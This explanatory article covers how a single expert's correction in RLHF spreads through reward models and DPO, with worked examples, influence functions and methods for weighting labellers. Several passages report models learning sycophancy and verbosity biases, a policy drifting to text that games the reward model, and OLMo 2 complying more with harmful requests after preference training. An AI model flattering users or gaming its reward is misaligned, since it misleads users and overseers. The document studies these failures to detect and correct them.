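# How one expert's feedback in RLHF shapes a model's behaviour across a whole domain

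## What happens to an expert's correction in RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or grade a language model's answers. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on those judgments so that it can score any answer to any question, and then adjusts the language model until its answers score higher. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats RLHF as one part of post-training, which covers nearly everything a developer does to a model after its initial training on a very large body of text.

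Some of the people who judge the model's answers are specialists, such as doctors or programmers. A specialist's judgment that an answer is wrong, or worse than another, is a correction, however the developer records it.

Suppose a developer hires a kidney specialist to judge a model's medical answers. A man writes that his back aches and asks what he can take for it. The model's first answer recommends ibuprofen for a few days, with food. The specialist rejects it because ibuprofen can further damage diseased kidneys and the answer doesn't include a question about whether the man has kidney disease. She prefers a second answer, which is three times as long. It includes a question about his kidneys, an explanation of why that matters for ibuprofen, and a general warning about medicines and side effects.

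The kidney specialist has judged one exchange about one backache. The developer hopes her feedback will improve the model's advice on painkillers for everyone, in conversations that no kidney specialist will read.

### From a judgment to a trained model

RLHF usually starts from a model that can already hold a conversation. Developers produce this model by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce answers that people wrote. Four more stages follow, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still describes this sequence as standard.

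The developer first gives the model a set of prompts and has it write two or more answers to each. Lambert reports that answers from the model being trained, or from closely related models, work best because each model has its own writing patterns. The expert is therefore correcting something this model tends to produce.

Most developers then ask people to judge the model's answers by comparing them because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. However, the preferred answer may be bad and still be better than the alternatives shown. If both answers had recommended ibuprofen without asking a question, the specialist might still have had to pick one, and the data would have recorded her pick as the better answer.

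In the third stage, the developer trains the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Training adjusts the model so that preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. A formula called the Bradley-Terry model relates the gap between two answers' scores to the probability that a person prefers one to the other.

The last stage changes the language model itself, which researchers now call the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, which is the policy as it was before this stage. The specialist has no part in this stage because her work ended with the second.

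RLHF uses a reward model because people don't have time to judge everything a model does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Such training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far too much for a person to grade. They showed contractors pairs of clips, each a second or two long, fitted a reward model to the contractors' choices, and used that model to grade everything else. The contractors judged less than 1% of what the programs did, and between 30 minutes and five hours of their time was enough for most tasks. The method was designed to need few human judgments, not expert ones, and the contractors needed no expertise.

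Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors. For each prompt in the comparison data, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, giving 6 to 36 pairs. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model 33,000 and the final stage 31,000. No one labelled the answers in the final stage, so the reward model scored them all by extrapolating from judgments about other answers. An expert's correction can affect the policy at that stage only through the same extrapolation.

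Developers have since added much to this core process, and Liu and colleagues describe two additions that affect how much influence a human specialist has. In the first, feedback from AI, a capable language model replaces the human judge at far lower cost, though many developers keep some human judgments to maintain quality. In the second, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer directly. This works well for mathematics and code but would not help much with the backache, since no program can verify that asking about kidney disease was right. The balance of human and AI judgments used to train the latest models is not public, according to Lambert, but a specialist's labels are probably a small part of a large mixture.

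An expert's corrections may also never reach a model. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data supplier as weekly batches over about six weeks, in which the developer expects to throw out much of the early material for poor quality. Developers can spend millions of dollars on judgments that they never use in a finished model. Corrections that are kept take effect only after the next round of training.

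### Why the model cannot look the correction up

A finished language model calculates each answer from the text of the conversation and its weights, which are a very large set of numbers. The kidney specialist's correction affects those answers only through the weights it helped to change. In the third stage, it changes the reward model's weights, and therefore the scores the reward model gives. In the fourth stage, those scores change the policy's weights. When a different user asks about a sore knee, no program searches for the specialist's correction, and nothing she wrote appears in the conversation.

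A developer who later decides that the specialist was mistaken cannot undo her correction by deleting it from the dataset, because the trained weights stay the same until someone trains the model again. An answer also doesn't show which corrections shaped it. If the model asks a user about his kidneys, he cannot tell whether the question comes from one specialist, from fifty, or from medical text in the initial training.

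Some products attach a search tool or a library of documents to a model. If the specialist wrote a note for such a library, the model could draw on her actual words, but that is a separate technique from RLHF. Best-of-N sampling, which Liu and colleagues cover among the extensions of RLHF, is a closer case because it keeps using the reward model after training. The policy writes several answers to a user's question, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. The specialist's text still plays no direct part, because the score is computed from the reward model's weights, in which her judgment is mixed with everyone else's.

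### The forms a correction can take

The kidney specialist could record her objection in at least five ways, and the form decides where it enters training.

A comparison enters at the third stage as a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. Many interfaces let the judge mark how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight steps. Lambert notes that developers have commonly reduced this to a binary label before training the reward model. The label then doesn't distinguish a preference based on a danger to the patient from one based on a tidier paragraph.

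The developer usually turns scores, such as two out of five for the ibuprofen answer, into pairs by matching a higher-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one, then uses the pairs at the same stage. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat products give an even simpler score, which a few algorithms can train on directly.

If the specialist rewrites the answer, her version is used earlier, in supervised fine-tuning, as an example for the model to imitate. A rewrite is the most complete kind of correction and the slowest to produce. Fine-tuning pushes the model towards particular wording, token by token, whereas a comparison applies to the whole answer and provides an example to avoid as well as one to prefer.

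The standard sequence has no fixed place for a written comment such as "never suggest this drug before asking about the kidneys". A person or a model has to convert it into a revised answer or a label first. In Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic and described by Liu and colleagues, a model criticises its own answers against a list of written principles and rewrites them, and the rewritten answers are used for supervised fine-tuning. A specialist's comment could be handled the same way.

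Finally, she could add a criterion to a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading answers. The criterion is used at the fourth stage, where a grader model checks the policy's answers against the rubric during training.

Comments and rubric criteria preserve the specialist's reason, at least until they are converted, while comparisons and scores drop it. Developers still usually collect preferences as comparisons, so their data will normally record that the second answer beat the first, but nothing about kidneys except what the answers themselves mention.

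### Training on pairs without a reward model

Not every developer trains a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can train the policy on preference pairs directly. Their method, usually shortened to DPO, starts from the same objective as RLHF, a high reward with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. They proved that any policy which is optimal for that objective implies a reward of its own. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, and so cancels when one compares two answers to it, the implied reward is

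β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer has a high implied reward if training has made it much more probable than it used to be. DPO adjusts the weights so that the preferred answer in each pair gains on the rejected one by this measure, and it gives most weight to pairs that the policy still has in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left that weighting out, the model's text could degenerate.

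In its developers' tests on controlling the sentiment of text, summarisation and short dialogues, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The models had up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. Liu and colleagues favour neither method overall. They think a separate reward model can be the better choice when there are few judgments or DPO's assumptions are doubtful, but that DPO is much simpler to run.

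In RLHF, a reward model trained on the kidney specialist's judgments and those of others scores thousands of new answers to prompts that nobody has labelled, and the policy trains on those scores. DPO, in its basic form, trains only on the pairs in the dataset. Her correction can still change answers to other questions, but only because the same weights produce all of the model's answers.

### Four lessons from one rejected answer

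The two answers about the man's backache differ in several ways at once, and the label does not single out the difference that the specialist cared about. Training might draw any of these lessons from the pair:

1. Ibuprofen is risky for people with kidney disease.
2. Ask about kidney function before suggesting a painkiller.
3. Add a warning to every answer about a drug.
4. Write longer answers.

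All four lessons fit the label equally well, but they change the model's later answers in different ways. If a woman mentions her kidney disease and asks about ibuprofen, the first lesson, about ibuprofen, is enough to protect her. If a student asks what to take for a headache, the second makes the model ask about his kidneys before it answers. The third adds a warning to an answer about hay fever tablets, and the fourth makes a soup recipe longer. Training can strengthen all four a little, in proportions that depend on the rest of the data. If other judges have often preferred short answers, for instance, their comparisons will counteract the fourth.

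Something close to the lesson about length happens in practice. Lambert lists a preference for wordy answers among the known biases in human judgments that pass into trained models. Liu and colleagues report that policies can drift into verbose text that scores well with the reward model but badly with people. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, though they did not trace this to particular judgments.

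One can measure how far a correction spreads by training a model with and without it, putting the same new questions to both versions, and comparing their answers. InstructGPT gives some reason to expect spread. Its training data was more than 96% English and included very few tasks about code, yet it could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. Ouyang and colleagues found this by trying examples rather than by systematic measurement, so the finding doesn't show how far a single correction spreads.

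Measuring how far a correction spreads doesn't show whether it should spread that far. The lesson about length could affect every subject the model covers even if it should affect none of them. The lesson about ibuprofen should extend to naproxen, a related painkiller that carries a similar risk. The rule about asking first is harder to judge. A kidney specialist, who spends her days with people whom a painkiller could harm, may well want the model to ask everyone. A family doctor might think the question a nuisance for a healthy twenty-year-old with a headache. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values at large. In one field of medicine, that group could be a single specialist.

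## How one comparison changes the reward model

The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, links the reward model's scores to the specialist's choices. As Lambert explains, it gives every item a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one item to another is the first item's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If the backache answer with the kidney question has strength 3 and the plain ibuprofen answer has strength 1, the model predicts that a judge will choose the answer with the question 75% of the time.

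Developers write each strength as the exponential of a score r, which can take any value. The probability then depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the judge preferred and y_l is the one she rejected. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

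Because only the gap between scores matters, comparisons cannot determine their absolute level. Liu and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. A score of 4 is therefore meaningful only relative to the reward model's other scores.

### The size and direction of the change

Training needs a measure of how badly the model predicted the specialist's choice. For one comparison, this loss is

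−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

The loss is close to zero when the model gives her choice a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Training reduces the average loss by moving the weights in small steps. If p is the probability that the model currently gives to her choice and θ stands for the weights, one step on one pair is

change in θ = η (1 − p) ∇[ r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ]

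The gradient, written ∇, is the direction of change in the weights that would widen the score gap fastest. The learning rate η is the step size, which the developer chooses.

The factor (1 − p) measures how much the label departs from the model's prediction. If the model assigns a 95% probability to the specialist's choice, the factor is 0.05. If it assigns only 5%, the factor is 0.95, nineteen times as large. Labels that confirm the model's predictions therefore barely change the model, however much expertise went into them. The formula also has no term for why a label was surprising, so a careless click on the wrong answer can produce as large a step as a label based on real insight.

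The gradient is easiest to follow when the score is a weighted sum of features of the answer. It is then simply the difference between the two answers' features:

change in weights = η (1 − p) [ φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l) ]

where φ(x, y) is the list of features. Liu and colleagues note that fitting such a model amounts to logistic regression on feature differences, which is a standard statistical method. Whatever the two answers have in common cancels out. Both answers to the man with the backache are polite and in English, so the comparison has no effect on how the model scores politeness or English.

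### A worked example with two features

Suppose the reward model uses only two features. The first is 1 if the answer includes a question about the user's kidneys and 0 if it doesn't. The second measures length and rises by one each time the word count triples. The rejected ibuprofen answer has features (0, 2), and the longer answer the specialist preferred has (1, 3). Both weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 1.

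At zero weights both answers score 0, so the model gives her choice a 50% probability and the factor (1 − p) is 0.5. The feature difference is (1, 1), so one step changes the weights to (0.5, 0.5). The rejected answer now scores 1 and the preferred answer 2, which raises the probability of her choice to 73%.

Two soup recipes with lengths 2 and 3, neither of which mentions kidneys, score 1 and 1.5. The model therefore predicts that a judge will prefer the longer recipe 62% of the time, even though the specialist has never judged a recipe.

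The reward model can score a longer answer above one that asks the question the expert cared about. If somebody asks about a sore knee, an answer of length 2 that asks about the kidneys scores 1.5, while an answer of length 4 that never mentions them scores 2.

Training on the same pair again does not help, because each further step raises both weights equally. The next step takes both to about 0.77. It is smaller than the first because the model now predicts her choice better.

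Suppose instead that the developer had shown her two answers of the same length, with features (0, 3) and (1, 3). The difference is (1, 0), and one step gives weights of (0.5, 0), so the two soup recipes now tie. The specialist has applied the same medical judgment, but this time the rejected answer matched the preferred one in length. What the model learns from an expert depends on the alternative she was shown as well as on her opinion.

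A comparison on another subject can also separate the two features. If the weights are (0.5, 0.5) and another judge prefers the shorter soup recipe, the length weight falls to about −0.12 and the kidney weight stays at 0.5. (Judges who disagree about the same pair are a different problem, which the next section takes up.)

Two features with equal weights can have unequal effects on a model's behaviour. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study linear models of this kind and summarise what a model does in use by its impact. To calculate it, they multiply the feature difference in each choice between two answers by the amount by which the model's probability departs from 50%, then average over all the choices. Suppose that in 98 of 100 choices the answers differ only by one unit of length, and in the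 other two they differ only in whether they ask about kidneys. With weights of (0.5, 0.5), the impact is 0.120 on length and 0.002 on the kidney question. Because almost any two answers differ in length, the accidental lesson about length affects far more choices than the intended lesson about kidneys.

The intended lesson is also too broad. A soup recipe that included a question about the cook's kidneys would gain half a point. Preventing this requires another feature, such as "asks about kidneys when the user wants a painkiller". Wojtowicz and colleagues note that a linear model can represent more complicated preferences if someone adds such features.

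### The same step in a neural network

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score. The new layer computes the score from the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer, which Liu and colleagues give as 4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 12,288 for GPT-3. These numbers are features the language model learned earlier, not ones written by hand, so none has a label such as "length". *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) warns that a reward model may inherit and amplify signals in them that have nothing to do with preference. Training usually adjusts the layers below the new one too, so the features change along with the weights on them.

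The formula for the step still holds, with the gradient now taken over millions or billions of weights. Let g be the gradient of the score gap between the specialist's two answers, and g′ the gradient of the gap between two answers to some other prompt. After one small step on her pair,

change in the other gap ≈ η (1 − p) (g′ · g)

The dot product g′ · g multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large and positive when the same changes to the weights would widen both gaps. When it is zero, her correction has no effect on the other prompt, and when it is negative, the other gap moves the opposite way. In the two-feature example, the difference is (0, 1) for the soup recipes and (1, 1) for the backache answers. Their dot product is 1, and half of that, 0.5, is the lead the longer recipe gained.

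The correction's effect on other prompts depends on this overlap, not on any medical definition of the correction's subject. A question about naproxen may overlap strongly with the specialist's pair because the network represents naproxen and the drug in that pair similarly. An unrelated question may also overlap with the pair because one of its answers is longer or more cautious than the other. A later section covers experiments on how far real corrections spread.

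Closely matching the two answers has a drawback. If they are nearly identical, their gradients nearly cancel, so the reward model changes only slightly even if it ranks them the wrong way round. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed that the size of the gradient depends on both the prediction error and the distance between the model's representations of the two answers. This relation is exact for the scoring layer, and they derived an upper bound for the layers below. They confirmed the effect by grouping pairs with nearly the same prediction error and finding that gradients grew with distance within each group.

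An expert's most valuable corrections may give the reward model only a weak training signal. If a specialist rejects an answer because one digit in a dose is wrong, the network can represent the rejected and preferred answers almost identically, even though their consequences are opposite. On RewardBench, a test set for reward models, Xie and colleagues found the smallest distances between the two answers' representations, and the weakest gradients, in the reasoning category, where one slip can ruin an otherwise good answer. Their remedy, NormBT, gives extra weight to pairs whose representations are close together. With reward models of about 2 and 3 billion parameters, it improved results in that category by more than 5% in some cases. So a developer should probably match the specialist's two answers on irrelevant features, then compensate for the weaker signal that results.

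### Influence functions

The dot product describes only a single training step, but by the end of training, thousands of other comparisons have changed the same weights. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate what one example contributes to the finished model.

Let θ* be the weights that minimise the average loss over all n training pairs. Now give pair i slightly more weight, ε, and find the new minimum. The influence of the pair on some quantity f, such as a score gap on a different prompt, is the rate at which f changes as ε moves away from zero:

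I_f(i) = − ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(θ*)

Here ℓ_i is the loss on pair i, and ᵀ turns the first gradient into a row so that the product is a single number. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from θ* in each direction. Removing the pair means setting ε = −1/n, which changes f by roughly −I_f(i)/n.

This is the earlier dot product with H⁻¹ inserted between the two gradients, where H⁻¹ accounts for everyone else's labels. Suppose thousands of other pairs differ in length but very few involve kidneys, so the rest of the data constrain the length weight a hundred times as strongly as the kidney weight. The specialist's pair then shifts the kidney weight a hundred times as far as the length weight, although a single step from zero shifted them equally. An expert's labels, including her mistaken ones, therefore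 have the most influence where few other people have given labels.

### Finding biased labels

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied this method to reward models. They set f to the loss on a small validation set of trusted comparisons kept out of training. A positive influence means that giving a label more weight would raise this loss, so they treated labels with high positive influence as suspect.

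The formula is hard to compute because H has a row and a column for every trained weight. Min and colleagues trained about 42 million weights in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so they approximated H⁻¹. They also compressed each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Without compression, the gradients for 100,000 pairs would have filled more than 15 terabytes.

Researchers took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and deliberately mislabelled some of them. In one experiment, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer. In another, they flipped 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic answer, the one that flattered the user or agreed too readily. The validation sets contained 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was shorter and 171 in which it was less sycophantic.

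The table compares influence functions with four simpler detectors. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen flipped label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Basis for suspicion | AUC, length | AUC, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on validation loss | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's low confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
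| Entropy (uncertainty) of the reward model's prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the validation examples | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from the nearest validation examples | 0.582 | 0.533 |

Influence functions also did better than asking GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro which answer was more helpful. At the same false alarm rate, their margin over GPT-4o was 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy.

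These rankings are good, but they would make a poor automatic filter. To catch 80% of the labels flipped for length, the detector also has to flag about a third of the untouched ones. In a set of 15,000 labels, it would flag about 5,500, of which roughly 790 were flipped. A developer who deleted every flagged label would therefore lose about six untouched labels for every flipped one removed.

The method also found doubtful labels in the original data. Min and colleagues took the 100 labels with the most harmful influence in the length experiment and had four people judge the answers again without seeing the original labels. They disagreed with 47 of the labels, agreed with 38 and called 15 ties. Among 100 labels chosen at random, they disagreed with 13. With the sycophancy validation set, they disagreed with 55 of the most harmful labels and 33 of the random ones. A disagreement means only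 that these four people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, preferred the other answer. For a medical dataset, a developer would want specialists to do the checking.

### An expert who guides a non-expert

Min and colleagues also simulated a way to spread the judgment of an expert, Alice, without asking her to label everything. Alice and a non-expert, Bob, each judged answers by a weighted sum of four scores, for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, which real people had assigned in an existing dataset. Alice put most weight on correctness and a negative weight on verbosity. The researchers tried five sets of weights for Bob, all of which rewarded verbosity. Bob labelled 8,218 pairs of answers and Alice labelled 432. At the start, they agreed on about 73% of Bob's pairs.

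The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels, then calculated how each label influenced the model's loss on Alice's pairs. They sorted his labels into a more harmful half and a more helpful half, and fitted new weights for Bob that best separated the two halves. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, but the reward model's accuracy on her pairs rose by only 2.2%. Advice from the two distance-based detectors made Bob's labels worse.

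Alice and Bob are formulas that differ only in how much weight they give each criterion. Both use the same correctness score for every answer. But a non-specialist who labels the backache pair may not know that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys, so he may rate the dangerous answer as correct. Changing the weight he puts on correctness would not fix that. The experiment shows that influence functions can extract an expert's priorities from a few hundred comparisons, but it does not show that they can pass on her knowledge.

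### What influence can miss

Influence functions describe small changes around one finished model. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single well-defined minimum, which isn't true of neural networks, and Min and colleagues also approximate the Hessian. They acknowledge that the error may grow with model size and that nobody can check this against exact values for a large model. Direct checks take a lot of computation even on small models. *LoRIF* (2026), which concerns ordinary language-model training, describes an experiment that removed 50 examples, one at a time, from a set of 1,024 and retrained a small version of GPT-2 each time. The researchers repeated this with 50 random seeds to average out the randomness of training, which brought the total to 2,550 training runs.

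The result also depends on whose comparisons make up the validation set. When Min and colleagues replaced their concise validation set with one in which the better answers were longer, the AUC for length bias dropped to 0.202, far worse than guessing, because the planted errors looked helpful by that standard. A validation set from another dataset, with different kinds of prompts, gave an AUC of 0.620. As few as 50 suitable pairs were enough for good detection, which makes the method practical but also gives whoever chooses those pairs a great deal of power. If a kidney specialist disagreed with family doctors who skip the kidney question, whose labels looked like errors might depend on which of them chose the pairs.

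Flipping suspicious labels can push a model too far toward the validation set. When the researchers flipped the most suspicious 9.84% of labels and retrained, accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer was better rose from 50% to 64%, higher than the 59% from training on data without planted errors. On pairs where the longer answer was better, accuracy fell from 45% to 38%.

All these figures describe the reward model and don't show how the policy's answers change.

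### Tracing a model's behaviour to its labels

Tracing a behaviour to particular comparisons is somewhat easier with direct preference optimization, since the policy trains on the pairs themselves. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released its 378,341 preference pairs. Training on these pairs had made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests when the user added a harmless instruction about format. To find the pairs responsible, they measured how the model's internal activations differed between the old and new behaviour, then compared that difference with the one between the preferred and rejected answers in each pair.

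The researchers then removed the 30,000 pairs that matched best and retrained the model. The rate of harmful answers fell from 7.6% to 2.9%, whereas removing 30,000 random pairs lowered it only to 6.7%. Swapping the labels on the suspect pairs lowered it to 1.7%. Because the model was retrained, these results are stronger evidence of cause than an influence score, but they show the effect of changing 8% of the dataset at once, not one label. The labels also came from GPT-4o, not from people.

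Xiao and Aranguri got their largest reduction, to 1.2%, by removing every pair whose preferred answer came from one of four language models that were over-represented among the suspect pairs. A developer could measure a human expert's influence in the same way, by removing all her labels, retraining, and comparing the new model's answers with the original's. None of the experiments described here did this.

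Some behaviours may not come from a small set of labels. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports using Xiao and Aranguri's method to look for the source of sycophancy. Removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce it, which suggests the cause was spread thinly over much of the data. The preference for longer answers could arise in a similar way, with each expert's comparisons adding a little.

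Once reinforcement learning begins, researchers can try to trace behaviour to the policy's own training answers instead of to comparison pairs. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) scores training examples by their effect on validation loss, using gradient dot products summed over several saved versions of the model. Nautiyal's *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such scores. Nautiyal planted a habit in a 1.5-billion-parameter model by giving extra reward to answers that contained a nonsense word. In a closely matched earlier setup, retraining without the rewarded answers weakened the habit in all three runs, while removing the same number of random answers had no effect, so the rewarded answers were a real cause of the habit.

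Gradient methods still had trouble finding it. Ranking the training steps by gradient size, without reference to the habit, did at least as well as the best targeted method in two of three runs. Scores for individual answers changed from run to run, and even between fresh samples from the same trained model. This is one researcher's work on one small model, and other methods may do better. But the experimenter's rule rewarded these answers directly, whereas an investigator looking for the kidney specialist's label would also have to trace the behaviour back through the reward model.

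## How one expert's label is combined with everyone else's

Suppose the developer shows the backache pair to the kidney specialist and to nine labellers without medical training. The specialist prefers the answer with the kidney question, while the other nine prefer the shorter answer that just recommends ibuprofen. If the developer pools the labels, it trains the reward model on all ten judgments as if one person had made them. The formula Liu and colleagues give for fitting the reward model averages over comparisons and has no term for who made each one.

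Let g be the lead in score of the answer the specialist prefers. The total loss on the ten labels is

−log σ(g) − 9 log σ(−g)

The loss is lowest when σ(g) equals 1/10, the share of labels that agree with her. That gives g = ln(1/9), or about −2.2, so the answer she rejected scores well above the one she chose. Fitting one reward to pooled labels is in effect a vote, so her dissent narrows the gap but doesn't change which answer scores higher. Without her label, the nine unanimous labels would push g towards minus infinity.

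The ten people don't have to judge the same pair. Suppose each of them judges a pair of answers to a different question about painkillers, and the two answers in each pair differ only in whether they include a question about kidneys. The reward model still has only one weight to fit, so the arithmetic is the same and the weight on the kidney question is −2.2. The nine can therefore outvote the specialist on her own subject without seeing the exchange she judged.

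If she is the only labeller, the loss is just −log σ(g), which keeps falling as the gap g grows, so on its own it would make training widen the gap without limit. Comparisons on similar prompts limit the gap, and so does regularisation, a penalty on large values. With a penalty of λg²/2 and no similar prompts, the gap settles at about 1.6 when λ is 0.1 and at about 3.4 when λ is 0.01. The reward model would then give her choice a probability of 84% or 97%, depending on which λ the developer chose, even though the evidence about kidneys is the same in both cases.

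### Weighting labels by reliability

A kidney specialist's view of ibuprofen should presumably count for more than a general labeller's. Suppose that one of the two answers really is better, that she picks the better one 95% of the time, and that each generalist does so 60% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that nobody has a prior reason to favour either answer. If m generalists oppose her, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that she is right:

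ln(0.95/0.05) − m ln(0.60/0.40) = 2.94 − 0.41m

The result against seven generalists is 0.11, which gives her a 53% chance of being right, so her label is still chosen. Against nine, the result is −0.70, a 33% chance. Two generalists would have been enough to outvote her under pooling.

This calculation's weak point is its assumption that labellers err independently. Generalists who don't know about the risk to the kidneys will all make the same mistake for the same reason. If their errors coincided completely, their nine votes would carry no more information than one, and the chance that the specialist is right would be 93%.

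A milder overlap has an even larger effect. Suppose that on one question in ten the generalists share a misconception and all choose the worse answer, while on the rest each is independently right two-thirds of the time. Each generalist is still right 60% of the time. But if all nine oppose the specialist, the chance that she is right is now about 99%, because nine people judging independently would rarely all agree, so a shared misconception is the likelier explanation.

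So a developer who knows only how accurate each person is cannot tell whether to believe the expert. The developer also needs to know why people make mistakes, and specialists who trained on the same textbooks may share misconceptions too.

### Rationality and the choice of labeller

Researchers usually build reliability into the Bradley-Terry model with one extra number per labeller, called rationality and written β:

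P(labeller k prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ( β_k [ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ] )

A labeller with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a large β almost always chooses the answer with the higher true reward. If the true gap is 1, a β of 2.94 corresponds to the specialist's 95% accuracy and a β of 0.41 to the generalists' 60%. Using these values to fit the reward to the ten backache labels gives a gap of about −0.14, compared with −2.2 under pooling. If seven generalists disagree with the specialist instead of nine, the gap is slightly positive, which is consistent with the log-odds.

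Using a single β per person assumes that each person is equally reliable on every topic, but a kidney specialist may be no better than anyone else at judging a soup recipe. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) lets β depend on the comparison as well as on the labeller. A developer then has to decide both what to ask and whom to ask, which is the problem the title refers to.

They tested the idea with four simulated teachers, each reliable in a different region of two control tasks. A simulated walking figure earned an average final reward of 259 when the program chose a teacher at random for each comparison, and 890 when it always chose the teacher with the highest β. On the other task, balancing a pole on a cart, the average rose from 396 to 756, but the five runs varied so widely that this is much weaker evidence.

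Some comparisons fell outside every teacher's expertise because they paired behaviour from one teacher's region with behaviour from another's. A medical equivalent might be choosing between an answer that protects the kidneys and one that protects the heart. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid such comparisons by pairing similar clips. This raised the walking reward to 950 but lowered the pole-balancing reward to 580, possibly because comparing similar clips provides little information. A mixed strategy, which also favoured pairs for which the reward model's predicted ranking was uncertain, did well on both tasks, scoring 939 on walking and 794 on pole-balancing.

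The program had each teacher's true β for every comparison. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that no developer would have this information about real people, and leave estimating it to later work. A developer can send medical questions to doctors, but a job title only roughly indicates who is reliable on a particular question.

### Learning whom to trust

In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) estimate each expert's reliability from the labels themselves. Their method replaces β with a trust value for each expert and fits it together with the reward. Trust can be positive, near zero or negative. A negative value reverses the expert's labels, so the method can still use labels from someone who is consistently wrong. It needs only an identifier for the expert who gave each label, and no two experts have to judge the same pair.

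The labels alone cannot show which experts are right, because reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves the model's predictions unchanged. If one solution has mostly reliable experts and a few contrarians, the reversed solution has a few reliable experts and mostly contrarians. Hosseini and colleagues choose between them by starting training with equal trust in every expert and every reward at zero, so the first step is an ordinary fit to everyone's pooled labels. Trust then rises for experts who agree with the emerging reward and falls for those who don't, so the majority determines who counts as reliable.

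In simulations with three reliable experts and one who systematically reversed the right answer, the method recovered the correct reward in all 200 runs. With one reliable expert and three who reversed the answer, it failed in all 200, because it treated the three as reliable and inverted the labels of the one who was right. In a test with ten experts, it recovered the correct reward about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered the systematically wrong ones.

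Hosseini and colleagues also trained simulated robots and moving figures on labels from simulated experts, most of whom were reliable. With one adversary among four experts, their method reached about 85% success on a manipulation task, roughly twice the rate of the best competing method. Training on the true reward reached 100%.

Nine generalists with the same misconception would look like a reliable majority under this method, and the kidney specialist would look like the contrarian. The method would probably discount her labels on kidneys, the subject she knows best. It might not go as far as inverting them, because it assigns her a single trust value for all subjects and she may agree with the others on most questions. When a simulated expert reversed only a quarter or half of its judgments at random, its trust value settled near zero or slightly above, though the comparison is loose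 because her dissent would not be random.

To remedy this, Hosseini and colleagues suggest external anchors, such as a small set of trusted comparisons like Min and colleagues' validation sets. But the result would again depend on who chose the comparisons. Hosseini and colleagues cite work by Czempin and others, who estimate expertise separately for different contexts and use a trusted subset of this kind to choose the final model. RE-PO, another method they cite, applies reliability weighting to language models. The developer estimates each annotator's reliability and each label's correctness together, then reweights training accordingly.

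### Hidden context and the Borda count

Reliability weighting treats disagreement as error, but the nine generalists and the specialist may all be right if the generalists chose the answer that suits them and the specialist chose the one that suits her patients. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for facts that affect which answer is better but are absent from the training data, such as who the labeller is, what they were asked to judge, and whether the user has kidney disease.

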